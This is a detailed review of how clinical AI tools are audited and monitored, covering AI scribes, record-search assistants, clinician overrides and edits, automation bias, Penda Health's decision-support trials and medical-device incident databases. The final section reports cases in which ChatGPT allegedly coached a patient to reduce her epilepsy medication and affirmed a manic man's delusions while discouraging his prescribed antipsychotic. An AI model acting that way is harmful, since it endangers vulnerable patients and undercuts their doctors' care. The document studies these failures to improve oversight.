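Omissions have remained the most common problem. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* compared five products on the same simulated visits. The products' notes had average error rates between 16.7% and 46.1%, and omissions made up about three-quarters or more of each one's errors.

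The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined 20 scribes that the province had approved for purchase. According to *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, 17 missed key details about mental health in simulated visits, 12 recorded information incorrectly and 9 invented information. Will Falk, a consultant, objected in an interview with Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the test covered products from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. Falk's first point is fair, since the audit is weak evidence about current products. His second depends on how well clinicians review the notes, and physicians missed most of the planted errors in the experiment by Biro and colleagues described earlier.

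Another audit in which physicians rated their own notes gave broadly favourable results. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 494 notes, collected in Hawaii between December 2024 and February 2025. Physicians gave 84.6% of notes a 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy and 80.8% for thoroughness, according to the published counts. The form had no question about how much harm an error could do.

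Studies comparing AI and human notes have produced conflicting results. HealthDay (2026) reports on a US Veterans Health Administration study that tested 11 AI scribes and 18 human note takers on five simulated visits. Raters who did not know who wrote each note consistently scored the AI notes lower. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, by contrast, AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40 and clinicians' notes for the same appointments scored 34.6.

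The choice of human notes may explain much of this difference. The veterans study used recordings, some with masked speakers, accents or background noise, and its human note takers wrote from them, according to NEJM Clinician. The other study used notes clinicians had written during ordinary work, and had only 18 pairs. Its AI notes scored higher on thoroughness and organisation but slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5), so a total quality score can rise while accuracy falls.

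### Scoring seven versions of one scribe

An audit of one version of an AI scribe soon goes out of date. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of Hyperscribe in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. Hyperscribe, made by the US electronic health record supplier Canvas Medical, converts speech into structured chart entries such as diagnoses and medication orders.

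The test set has 823 cases, of which 736 come from real visits by 168 patients and 87 are synthetic. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, two for each case. Each rubric lists what a good note of that visit should contain and weights each item by clinical importance. The team accepted a rubric only if the note its author considered best outscored the one they considered worst when a language model scored both repeatedly. The same model then scored ten notes per case from each version.

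| Main change in the version | Median score | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| More structured data format | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Separate processing of each note section | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer foundation models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

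Three rounds of engineering barely changed the median, but it rose by 11 points when Canvas switched to newer foundation models, the general-purpose language models on which the product runs. A scribe's quality can therefore depend heavily on a component that its supplier buys from another company, and a later model update could reduce that quality just as suddenly.

Some notes could also be very poor despite the high median. Scores for the last three versions had a standard deviation of about 28 points. That would happen, for example, if one note in ten scored zero and the others about 95%. At least a quarter of notes scored 100%, so the rubrics could no longer measure improvements in the best notes.

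Clinicians also sent 107 comments while using Hyperscribe between September and December 2025. The share reporting errors fell from 79% to 30%, and the positive share rose from 14% to 45%. The December percentages are consistent with as few as 20 comments that month, six of them reporting errors. Because the percentages are shares of comments rather than visits, the error share would also fall if satisfied users began to comment more often.

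Clinicians spent 919 hours, including training, writing and validating the rubrics. A language model can write a rubric for about two cents, compared with $29.50 for a clinician. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) found that in later experiments the model's rubrics and clinicians' rubrics agreed on the ranking of notes about as closely as two clinicians' rubrics did. This was partly because most notes scored near the maximum by then.

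Canvas funded the Hyperscribe study and employed four of its nine authors. The other five had served as clinician evaluators. People without these ties need to repeat the study, which is feasible because Canvas has published the software's code.

### Checking claims against the record

Record assistants are easier to audit in one respect, because the source is already in writing. Duke University's health system built one called Scout, which attaches a citation to each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. The log links every task to one user, one patient record, one response and its citations.

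Stanford's assistant, ChatEHR, logs each question and response, the parts of the record the user selected, and any rating. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports about 23,000 sessions in the three months after ChatEHR's general launch in September 2025.

Both teams checked claims with adapted versions of a method that Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VeriFact*. The software divides a response into claims, and an AI judge decides whether the patient's record supports each one. The judge classes an unsupported claim as a hallucination if the record contains nothing to support it, and as an inaccuracy if the record contradicts it.

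In a pilot in July 2025, 447 ChatEHR summaries averaged 2.49 unsupported claims each (0.74 hallucinations and 1.75 inaccuracies). After the launch, 719 summaries averaged 2.33 (0.73 and 1.60). This small drop is weak evidence of improvement, because the paper gives no margin of error and the number of users had grown from about 150 to more than 1,000. A manual review of the pilot errors found that most involved the order of events, numerical values, who had done something, or the overall plan of care.

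*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 70 outputs at Duke. The judge flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies, an average of 0.73 errors per output, and found no errors in 47 outputs. The team then checked all 187 claims in five patients' outputs by hand.

| AI judge's verdict | Claims | Supported on manual review | Unsupported on manual review |
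|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| Unsupported | 17 | 11 | 6 |

Only 35% of the judge's flags were correct. Two of the six unsupported claims were true but lacked a proper citation. The other four relied on outdated information or put symptoms in the wrong category. The judge missed no unsupported claims in this sample, but by the rule of three, up to about 1.8% of the claims it accepts could still be unsupported.

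The software can wrongly flag a claim when it fails to find the right passage. For each piece of a summary, Stanford's version retrieves at most 200 passages of 500 characters, or 100,000 characters in total, while patient records can be as long as 20 million tokens. If only 35% of Stanford's flags were right as well, the average would fall from 2.33 to about 0.8 unsupported claims per summary. The Stanford paper reports no comparable manual count, so the true rate remains uncertain.

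Checking claims against the record misses two other kinds of error. It misses omissions, because a summary that leaves out a drug allergy makes no false claim. It also misses errors in the record itself. If a scribe attributes a father's illness to the patient and the physician signs the note, a record assistant can repeat the error with a correct citation.

### What the teams changed

Some of the most useful findings were individual faults that an average error rate would hardly have shown. In April 2026, Duke clinicians testing a discharge summary task noticed that Scout sometimes misread written dose descriptions and added them up wrong. The totals looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew how clinicians document medication could spot the mistake. The team instructed Scout to copy medication information word for word and never calculate doses, first in that task and later for all users.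 No wrong total had entered a patient's chart.

A month later, the team found that if part of Scout's search failed midway, Scout could in principle answer without evidence, because it checked for evidence only once, after that part had finished its turn. The team moved the check to just before the final answer, where it runs even if the search has failed, and added two tests that run before every release. Yeh and colleagues did not have a complete series of incidents, so these two faults are examples rather than a full count.

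Duke also requires more evidence as more people use a saved prompt. A prompt for up to about five users must succeed in more than 85% of at least five test cases. If only five are run, all must succeed, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. The next stage, for up to about 20 users, requires at least 30 test runs. If all 30 succeeded, the highest compatible failure rate would fall to 9.5%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated these thresholds. Of 752 saved prompts, only two had completed approval for use across the health system.

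At Canvas, a clinician reported that a nearly perfect Hyperscribe note had attributed the psychiatric problems of the patient's father to the patient. The team traced the error to a vague instruction about who was speaking. It rewrote the instruction to separate patients, clinicians and relatives, and switched to speech recognition software that was better at telling speakers apart. Comments about misattribution then fell to two, but it is unclear which change helped because the team made both.

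Stanford plans to add a citation for each extracted fact and warnings on uncertain answers. Shah, Ambers and colleagues also recommend tracking how often users open the source documents, because people may stop checking as they get used to the tool.

### Why the error rates cannot be ranked

The main audits count different things.

| System | What counts as an error | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
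| UC Davis scribe | A hallucination rated 1–5 for harm | The author's memory of the visit | 11.5% of drafts |
| Hawaii scribe | An accuracy rating below 4 out of 5 | The author's memory of the visit | 15.4% of notes |
| Hyperscribe | An unmet requirement, weighted by importance | A rubric for the visit | About 5% of the possible score in the median note |
| Scout | An unsupported claim, according to an AI judge | The patient's record | 0.73 per output |
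| ChatEHR | An unsupported claim, according to a different AI judge | Passages retrieved from the record | 2.33 per summary |

The same mistake can be classified differently from one audit to another. Suppose a draft says that the patient has depression, when the patient's father had it. At UC Davis this is an accidental inclusion, because someone discussed depression during the visit. It would count as a hallucination if the draft were checked against a record that never mentions depression. In the Hyperscribe test, it would lower the score only if the rubric for that visit covered it.

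The unit of measurement matters just as much. Scout's results can be stated as 0.73 flagged claims per output or as 33% of outputs with at least one flag. In the outputs the team checked by hand, 3.2% of claims were unsupported. *Beyond human ears* cites hallucination rates of around 1–3% for scribes and warns that they depend on how researchers define and measure a hallucination. If 1.5% of sentences were invented, and the errors were independent, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one invented sentence.

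The tasks also differ. Scout performed structured tasks that physicians had designed for a trial, while ChatEHR's summaries answered whatever users asked. ChatEHR's rate is about three times Scout's, but this does not show that ChatEHR is less accurate. A fair ranking would need the same cases, definitions and reviewers for every system, as in the comparison of five scribes on simulated visits.

### What a note's author can miss

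The physician who saw the patient knows things that no recording contains, such as the look of a rash. If nobody mentioned the rash aloud, an outside reviewer might wrongly conclude that the draft invented it. But physicians judge a draft from memory, and they may not notice that it omits something they have forgotten. At UC Davis, half of the assessments took place more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter more than 21 hours after it. Reading the draft can also change what the physician remembers.

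Physicians cannot detect some errors in AI scribes' notes, even at the time of the visit. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in the note and the other repeated 12. Of the ten mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, the first scribe repeated eight and the second repeated all ten. A physician who does not speak the patient's language would have heard only the interpreter's version, so the note would seem correct.

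Bias is also hard to see, because a physician may have to compare many drafts to notice it. A scribe might, for example, leave out reports of pain more often for one group of patients than for another. The median UC Davis physician assessed 11 drafts, far too few to reveal such a pattern, so the four reports of bias are weak evidence of how common it is.

An outside reviewer can catch some of these errors by comparing the note with the visit. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* argues for auditing transcripts as well as notes, but transcripts can also be wrong. In the comparison of five scribes, the four that produced transcripts averaged 13.9 errors per visit, and about a fifth of these reached the note. The reviewer therefore needs the recording before it is deleted. In the Hawaii pilot, the supplier deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days.

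Using both kinds of reviewer also makes it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the author finds 20 errors in a set of notes, an outside reviewer finds 30, and 12 errors are on both lists. The author caught 12 of the reviewer's 30 errors, or 40%. If the two worked independently, the author's 20 errors are about 40% of the total, so there are about 50 errors in all. Together they found 38, so about 12 remain. The true number remaining will be higher if some errors are hard for both to notice, such as an interpreter's mistake when neither speaks the patient's language.

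## Overrides, edits and complaints as signals

Audits of AI scribes need reviewers with dedicated time, but clinicians who use an AI system already check its output as part of their job. When they reject a recommendation, correct a draft or complain, they leave evidence of a possible error. Hospitals can collect this evidence continuously at almost no cost and without outcome labels. The evidence is imperfect because people also reject good output and accept bad output.

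### The AI epidemiology proposal

*AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes basing AI oversight on how experts respond to AI outputs. The name comes from a comparison with public health, where Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer decades before biologists worked out the molecular mechanism. Similarly, an institution could learn which AI outputs tend to fail without understanding how the model produces them.

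The basic record has five fields.

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | What the user asked for | A treatment for the patient's condition |
| Conclusion | The AI's answer | Prescribe drug Y |
| Justification | The AI's stated reason | A guideline recommends drug Y |
| Override | Whether the expert decided differently | Yes |
| Corrective option | What the expert did instead | Prescribed drug Z |

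Software fills in the fields by comparing the AI's recommendation with what the expert enters in the usual record system, so nobody has to complete a form. With enough records, the software could warn a clinician that experts had overridden most similar recommendations. The last field is the most useful for finding faults. If a hospital knows only that doctors rejected 30% of the recommendations for a condition, it cannot tell what is wrong, but if it also knows that most of those doctors chose a lower dose, it has a specific fault to investigate.

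However, the comparison does not record why a decision differed. A doctor who prescribes drug Z because the pharmacy has run out of drug Y produces the same record as one who considers drug Y dangerous. A doctor who prescribes drug Y, as recommended, may never have read the recommendation. Tempest-Walters also warns that treating overrides as correct could entrench experts' biases, for instance if loan officers impose stricter terms on some groups than on others with the same risk of default. The proposed safeguard is to check overrides against real outcomes, but this brings back label lag.

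A later version of the framework shows experts a score for how well each output fits the institution's policies and the evidence. A low score may itself prompt an override, so override rates cannot cleanly validate the scores. In a small demonstration, an AI judge scored treatment plans that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists wrote for 19 fictional rheumatology patients. Its scores were fairly consistent when it repeated the task. On a scale from 1 to 3, it rated the specialists' plans above GPT-4's for following the guideline (2.53 against 2.16). It rated them below GPT-4's for support from evidence (1.95 against 2.11), partly because the specialists wrote terse justifications and used evidence from outside the guideline.

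The demonstration included no live overrides or patient outcomes, so it did not test whether override patterns predict harm. Kopanitsa's study of four hospital prediction systems gives little reason to expect that they do, because overrides there were only weakly associated with loss of calibration.

### Who gives feedback

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are a more explicit signal, but few people use them. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a language-model assistant built into the electronic records of an academic medical centre. Between September 2025 and April 2026, users rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). After the researchers removed follow-up questions, incomplete records and test queries, 878 ratings remained. That is about 27 a week across 129 departments, too few to detect a change in any one department.

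The researchers used these ratings to train a model that predicts, before the assistant replies, whether the user will reject the response. Its inputs are the text of the question, the user's role and department, and which language model will answer. For 19 weeks, they retrained it every week and tested it on the next week's ratings. The AUROC was 0.719 (95% confidence interval 0.670 to 0.767), compared with 0.618 for a model that used only the text of the question.

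Users rejected 168 of the 427 rated responses in the test period. With a strict threshold, the model flagged 25 responses, 22 of which users had rejected, but it missed the other 146 rejections. With a threshold low enough to catch 167 rejections, it flagged 415 of the 427 responses, which is hardly better than flagging everything. The strict threshold could help a hospital choose responses for review, but neither threshold would give a reliable count of bad responses.

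A rejection also reflects what the user expected. In the cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 responses they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. Physicians who gave reasons complained of false information and missing details, such as a patient's pacemaker. The physicians may have received worse responses than the nurse practitioners, or needed more detail. Either way, if more physicians began rating responses, the hospital's overall rejection rate would rise even if the assistant had not changed.

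Because users rate so few responses, it is also impossible to estimate the true share of bad responses from ratings alone. Suppose 5% of all responses deserve rejection, and users rate 12% of those but only 1% of the others. They would rate about 1.6% of all responses and reject 39% of those, which matches the data. But if users were equally likely to rate good and bad responses, the same figures would mean that 39% of all responses deserve rejection.

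More feedback is not necessarily more informative. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) examined an early version of Penda Health's AI Consult, which clinicians in Kenya could call up by pressing a button. In 2024, clinicians rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, leaving about 120 negative ratings from some 75,500 responses. Penda's own audit of this version found no harmful advice in 100 random cases, which is consistent with the positive ratings, but the auditors also saw many cases in which clinicians had ignored correct advice. A positive rating therefore did not mean that the clinician had acted on the response.

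### Reviews and complaints from the public

Patients have less medical knowledge to judge answers with. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) tested the 1,000 most-used medical chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customised versions of ChatGPT. They asked each chatbot an exam-style diagnostic question five times, and an AI judge scored the answers for factual accuracy. Accuracy was almost unrelated to a chatbot's number of conversations (correlation −0.03), positive reviews (−0.03) or negative reviews (−0.04). Three other measures of hallucination gave similar results.

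Users may still be able to recognise bad medical advice despite these correlations. About 70% of the chatbots scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for accuracy, so most differed little. An exam question also covers only a small part of what people ask. Four chatbots scored zero because they declined to give medical advice, which may have been the safest response.

The numbers of positive and negative reviews both rose almost in proportion to chatbot use, with correlations of 0.9999 and 0.97 respectively. A few very popular chatbots probably account for much of the correlation, but if a chatbot's use doubles, its complaints will probably double too, so an operator should track complaints per conversation. A lack of complaints is still weak evidence of safety, because 91% of the 6,233 medical chatbots that Ogundoyin and colleagues found in the store had no ratings.

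Complaints are more useful when someone investigates each one. At Penda, any staff member can file a report when a patient is harmed or nearly harmed. For the 2025 study of AI Consult, reviewers checked whether the AI's advice could have caused the harm, had failed to prevent it, or would have prevented it if the clinician had followed the advice. The remedy differs in each case: correcting the advice, extending what the tool checks, or changing how clinicians receive its warnings. The reviewers found no case in which the advice had actively caused harm.

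### What clinicians edit, and why

Clinicians edit AI-drafted notes far more often than they press feedback buttons. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts from two commercial AI scribes with the final versions of 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. They divided the changes into 713 edits, each of which could fall into several categories. Of these edits, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. Fewer changed terminology (11.6%) or tone or certainty (7.2%).

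The categories describe what an edit is about, not whether the draft was wrong, so they don't show how many edits corrected errors. In one edit about medication, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg", which looks like a correction. In another, a clinician replaced the brand name Lexapro with the generic escitalopram, which is a matter of style. Guo and colleagues had no recordings of the visits, so they could not check whether the drafts or the edits were right. They also chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so their sample does not show how often drafts need editing.

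The same research group then asked 30 clinicians why they edit. The counts below come from *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*.

| Reason | Clinicians who mentioned it | Example | Was the draft wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17 | The draft presents a drug for an overactive bladder as a treatment for infections | Yes |
| Specialty detail and completeness | 25 | The clinician adds symptoms that the patient denied having | Often incomplete |
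| Billing, legal protection and certainty | 25 | "Due to diabetes" becomes "likely due to diabetes" | Sometimes |
| Professional style and length | 26 | "Black stool" becomes "melena" | Usually not |

Accuracy was the least common reason for editing, though the table counts clinicians, not edits. The reasons overlap. Adding "likely" protects a doctor legally, but it can also correct a note in which the scribe turned a suspicion into a diagnosis. A hospital that ignored all legal and billing edits would miss those errors.

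Edit rates can also fall even if the software does not improve. Some of the clinicians had learned to say examination findings aloud so the scribe would record them. Clinicians may also stop using the scribe for sections it drafts badly, which removes the worst drafts from the count.

The hospital could avoid some of these problems by counting only edits that change a dose, the side of the body or the person a statement refers to. Reviewers could then compare a sample of these edits with the recording. Users' comments, such as the feedback entries from Hyperscribe's clinicians, can explain why they made a change, which an edit log does not record.

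### Automation bias

All these signals depend on users noticing errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the available evidence points to a different answer, makes this less likely. In the mammography experiment mentioned earlier, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists, even though they had the images in front of them.

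Automation bias makes the override rate a less reliable measure of AI error, because users don't override the errors they accept. Suppose radiologists would classify 80% of a set of scans correctly on their own, but only 40% when the AI suggests a wrong answer. They would then override 40 out of 100 wrong suggestions. A hospital that saw those 40 overrides and assumed radiologists corrected 80% of the AI's errors would estimate that it had made only 50.

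The bias also makes trends ambiguous. The next table compares four situations, each with 10,000 recommendations.

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Correct ones overridden | Override rate | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% | 200 |
| The system improves | 5% | 80% | 5% | 8.8% | 100 |
| Users reject less good advice | 10% | 80% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 200 |
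| Users become less careful | 10% | 50% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 500 |

The override rate falls by the same amount in the last three situations, but the number of wrong recommendations that users accept halves in one, stays the same in another and more than doubles in the third. The rise in acceptance at one of the FAMOS hospitals was ambiguous for the same reason.

### Measurements that separate the explanations

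To test users' vigilance directly, the hospital can insert recommendations it knows are wrong (seeded errors) and measure the share that users reject. It would need about 40 seeded errors before the change and 40 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 80% to 50%. It should use simulated cases or have software intercept any accepted error before it can affect a patient. Staff should know that the tests happen but not when. The seeded errors should also resemble real ones, since users may catch an absurd dose and still miss a plausible one. The 80% rejection rate in the table may be optimistic, given how many planted errors physicians missed in the earlier experiment with AI-drafted messages.

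Review time is easier to collect, because most systems already log when a user opens and signs an output. A 600-word note takes about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a clinician who signs it after 20 seconds has not read all of it. A gradual fall in review time is harder to interpret, since practice makes people faster. It is more worrying if clinicians begin to spend as little time on complicated cases as on simple ones. Long review times are weak evidence of careful reading, because a note can stay open while the clinician does something else.

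Blinded second reads measure how often users accept wrong recommendations. A second clinician decides a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first clinician's decision. If the hospital samples 200 accepted recommendations, it should expect about two wrong ones if the system has improved, four if users have stopped rejecting good advice, and 11 if they have become less careful. Second reads take the most clinical time. Some disagreements will be differences of opinion, so the hospital also needs a way to settle them.

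### The "left in red" rate at Penda Health

Penda's later work on AI Consult is the fullest example of an indicator based on clinicians' responses. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi between January and April 2025. By then AI Consult ran automatically in the background, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. A red warning opened a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge but could then ignore. The "left in red" rate was the share of visits in which the last assessment in at least one category was still red.

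Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the warnings. For the others, the tool ran in shadow mode, logging the warnings it would have given without displaying them. At first, the left in red rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups, so the warnings were making little difference. It then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at about 40% among those who did not. Easier cases or a more lenient model probably did not cause the fall, because either would have lowered the rate in shadow mode too.

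Penda's engineers had cut the average response time to under three seconds, because feedback had been arriving too late. Managers asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some patients had been collecting their medicine before the tool could check the prescription. Experienced colleagues gave weekly coaching, and each clinician received their own "left in red" rate and their rank among peers. The study does not show which of these changes mattered most.

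The share of visits in which the first assessment was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some problems before any warning appeared. But the "left in red" rate improved unevenly. It fell from 20% to zero for clinicians at the 10th percentile and rose towards the end for those at the 90th.

To test whether the colours corresponded to clinical errors, 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen the warnings. The table shows how often they found a clinically meaningful error, by the colour of the tool's last assessment.

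| Category | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

A red assessment was a sign of error for history, diagnosis and treatment, but for tests the colour did not indicate whether there was an error. The physicians also found errors in a third of the treatments that the tool had rated green. Their agreement about what counted as an error was low (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29), which makes all of these rates less certain.

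Once the coaching was under way, clinicians who saw the warnings made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors than clinicians who did not. In the first month, the reductions had been 6.4% and 4.3%, too small to distinguish from chance. The left-in-red rate and the error rate improved together. But the physicians judged errors from the written record alone, and a clinician can sometimes clear a warning by writing more without treating the patient differently. OpenAI funded the study and employed several of its authors.

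### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

A later trial in the same clinics measured patient outcomes (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). It randomised 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The trial counted treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

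Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) was consistent with no effect. Expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes more highly when clinicians had the tool. Better records did not lead to a measurable improvement in patients' health, but the trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures and could have missed a smaller benefit.

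The trial may also have understated what the tool can do. The trial added no incentives for clinicians to act on the warnings, whereas coaching and rankings had accompanied the earlier fall in the "left in red" rate. It also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably already learned from the tool.

A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red warnings and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified. Clinicians rejected the advice entirely in only 232 cases, so they must have followed it at least partly in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. A yes-or-no override field cannot record partial following, which was the most common response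 and, on these figures, accounted for many of the unjustified decisions.

The review also shows the danger of a zero target for the left in red rate. The panel rated 42 of the 1,000 warnings as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and a clinician ranked on how many warnings remain unresolved has a reason to follow those too.

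## Incident and case reports, with mental-health chatbots as the main example

Incident and case reports start with a person who came to harm, so they can reveal hazards that no indicator covers. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by the family of a woman with epilepsy. The family alleges that ChatGPT coached her to stop taking her prescribed medication and that she died as a result. A monitor that searches conversations for suicidal thoughts would probably have missed this. No court has tested the allegation, but it is enough reason to start counting replies that encourage people to cut down a prescribed drug without asking the prescriber.

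Such reports cannot give a rate, because the number of reports depends on three unknowns:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Few medical databases record how often a device is used, so incident reports usually can't be converted into rates, as a self-driving fleet's crashes can be using miles driven. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* gives the example of TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. In its first three years or so, US regulators received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunction or injury. After the manufacturer added AI in 2021, they received at least 100. The AI may have made the device more dangerous, but surgeons may also have used it more often or become more willing to report problems. The current owner told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

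### Adverse-event reports on AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that could cause them if it happened again. It publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them (63%). Their manufacturers may report more diligently than others, so these two products are not necessarily the most dangerous.

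Many reports lacked basic facts, and the gaps were larger than for medical devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The second row says 73%, but the paper's own counts (610 of 943) give 65%, which is still well above the general figure. Without a location, nobody can check whether a device fails more often in one kind of hospital.

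The categories are unreliable too. Only two reports recorded a death, and in both the reporter said the device was not involved. One injury report concerned a heart scan that wrongly showed no problem, but the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst. The only two reports about a platform for monitoring patients' heart rhythms described failures to send emergency alerts to staff, and both were filed as malfunctions.

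Some failures never produce a report. Babic and colleagues describe doctors who ignore a triage tool because they find it useless, which nobody would think to report as a malfunction. They also describe a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. The device is badly calibrated, but no single patient's result is evidence of a fault, so a system that collects individual cases will miss it.

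In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) matched 903 AI devices to MAUDE reports and to safety notices from 18 European countries, which makes it possible to estimate how much the reports miss.

| Reports or notices found | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 77 | 21 (27%) |
| None | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

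Devices with a report or safety notice were ten times as likely to have been recalled as those without, but about half of the recalled devices had neither. This comparison overstates the databases' value as a source of early warning, because manufacturers often issue a safety notice as part of a recall. The most common problems among recalled devices were with how people used them (12 of 43), followed by software problems (11).

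Late reporting weakens the warning further. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a study of all medical devices in which nearly 30% of MAUDE reports were late or lacked the dates needed to tell whether they were late. More than 95% of reports come from manufacturers, who have an interest in how an event is described.

The total number of reports on AI devices is uncertain. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) cites at least 1,401 between 2021 and October 2025, while *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266, of which 16% described actual harm. The two counts cover different periods and different lists of devices. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, examined 20 regulators' databases and found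 that most do not label devices that use AI. Researchers therefore have to compile their own lists and search for each product by name, which may differ between countries.

### What the chatbot cases have in common

General-purpose chatbots are not authorised as medical devices, so their harms come to light mainly through doctors, lawsuits and journalists. In the most informative clinical case, the doctors obtained the conversation. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. He slept about five hours in six nights and believed that his brain had been perfected. ChatGPT told him he was "not lost in delusion" and might be "a prototype for what's next". When he asked why he was in hospital, it suggested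 that others had mistaken a spiritual awakening for mania. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He refused it, citing a chatbot's advice.

In the same transcript, the chatbot also gives sensible advice, such as telling the patient to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode and call the chatbot's contribution speculative. The patient later wrote that he had become attached to the chatbot and had stopped listening to family, friends and doctors.

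Two other clinical cases involve heavy use. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with psychotic symptoms who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Some replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, so doctors had to investigate physical causes. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who improved little after six weeks of antipsychotic treatment and spent most evenings alone with a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerability, heavy use and the chatbot's tendency to agree combine to feed delusions. But psychosis can also make people withdraw and spend more time online, and three cases are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

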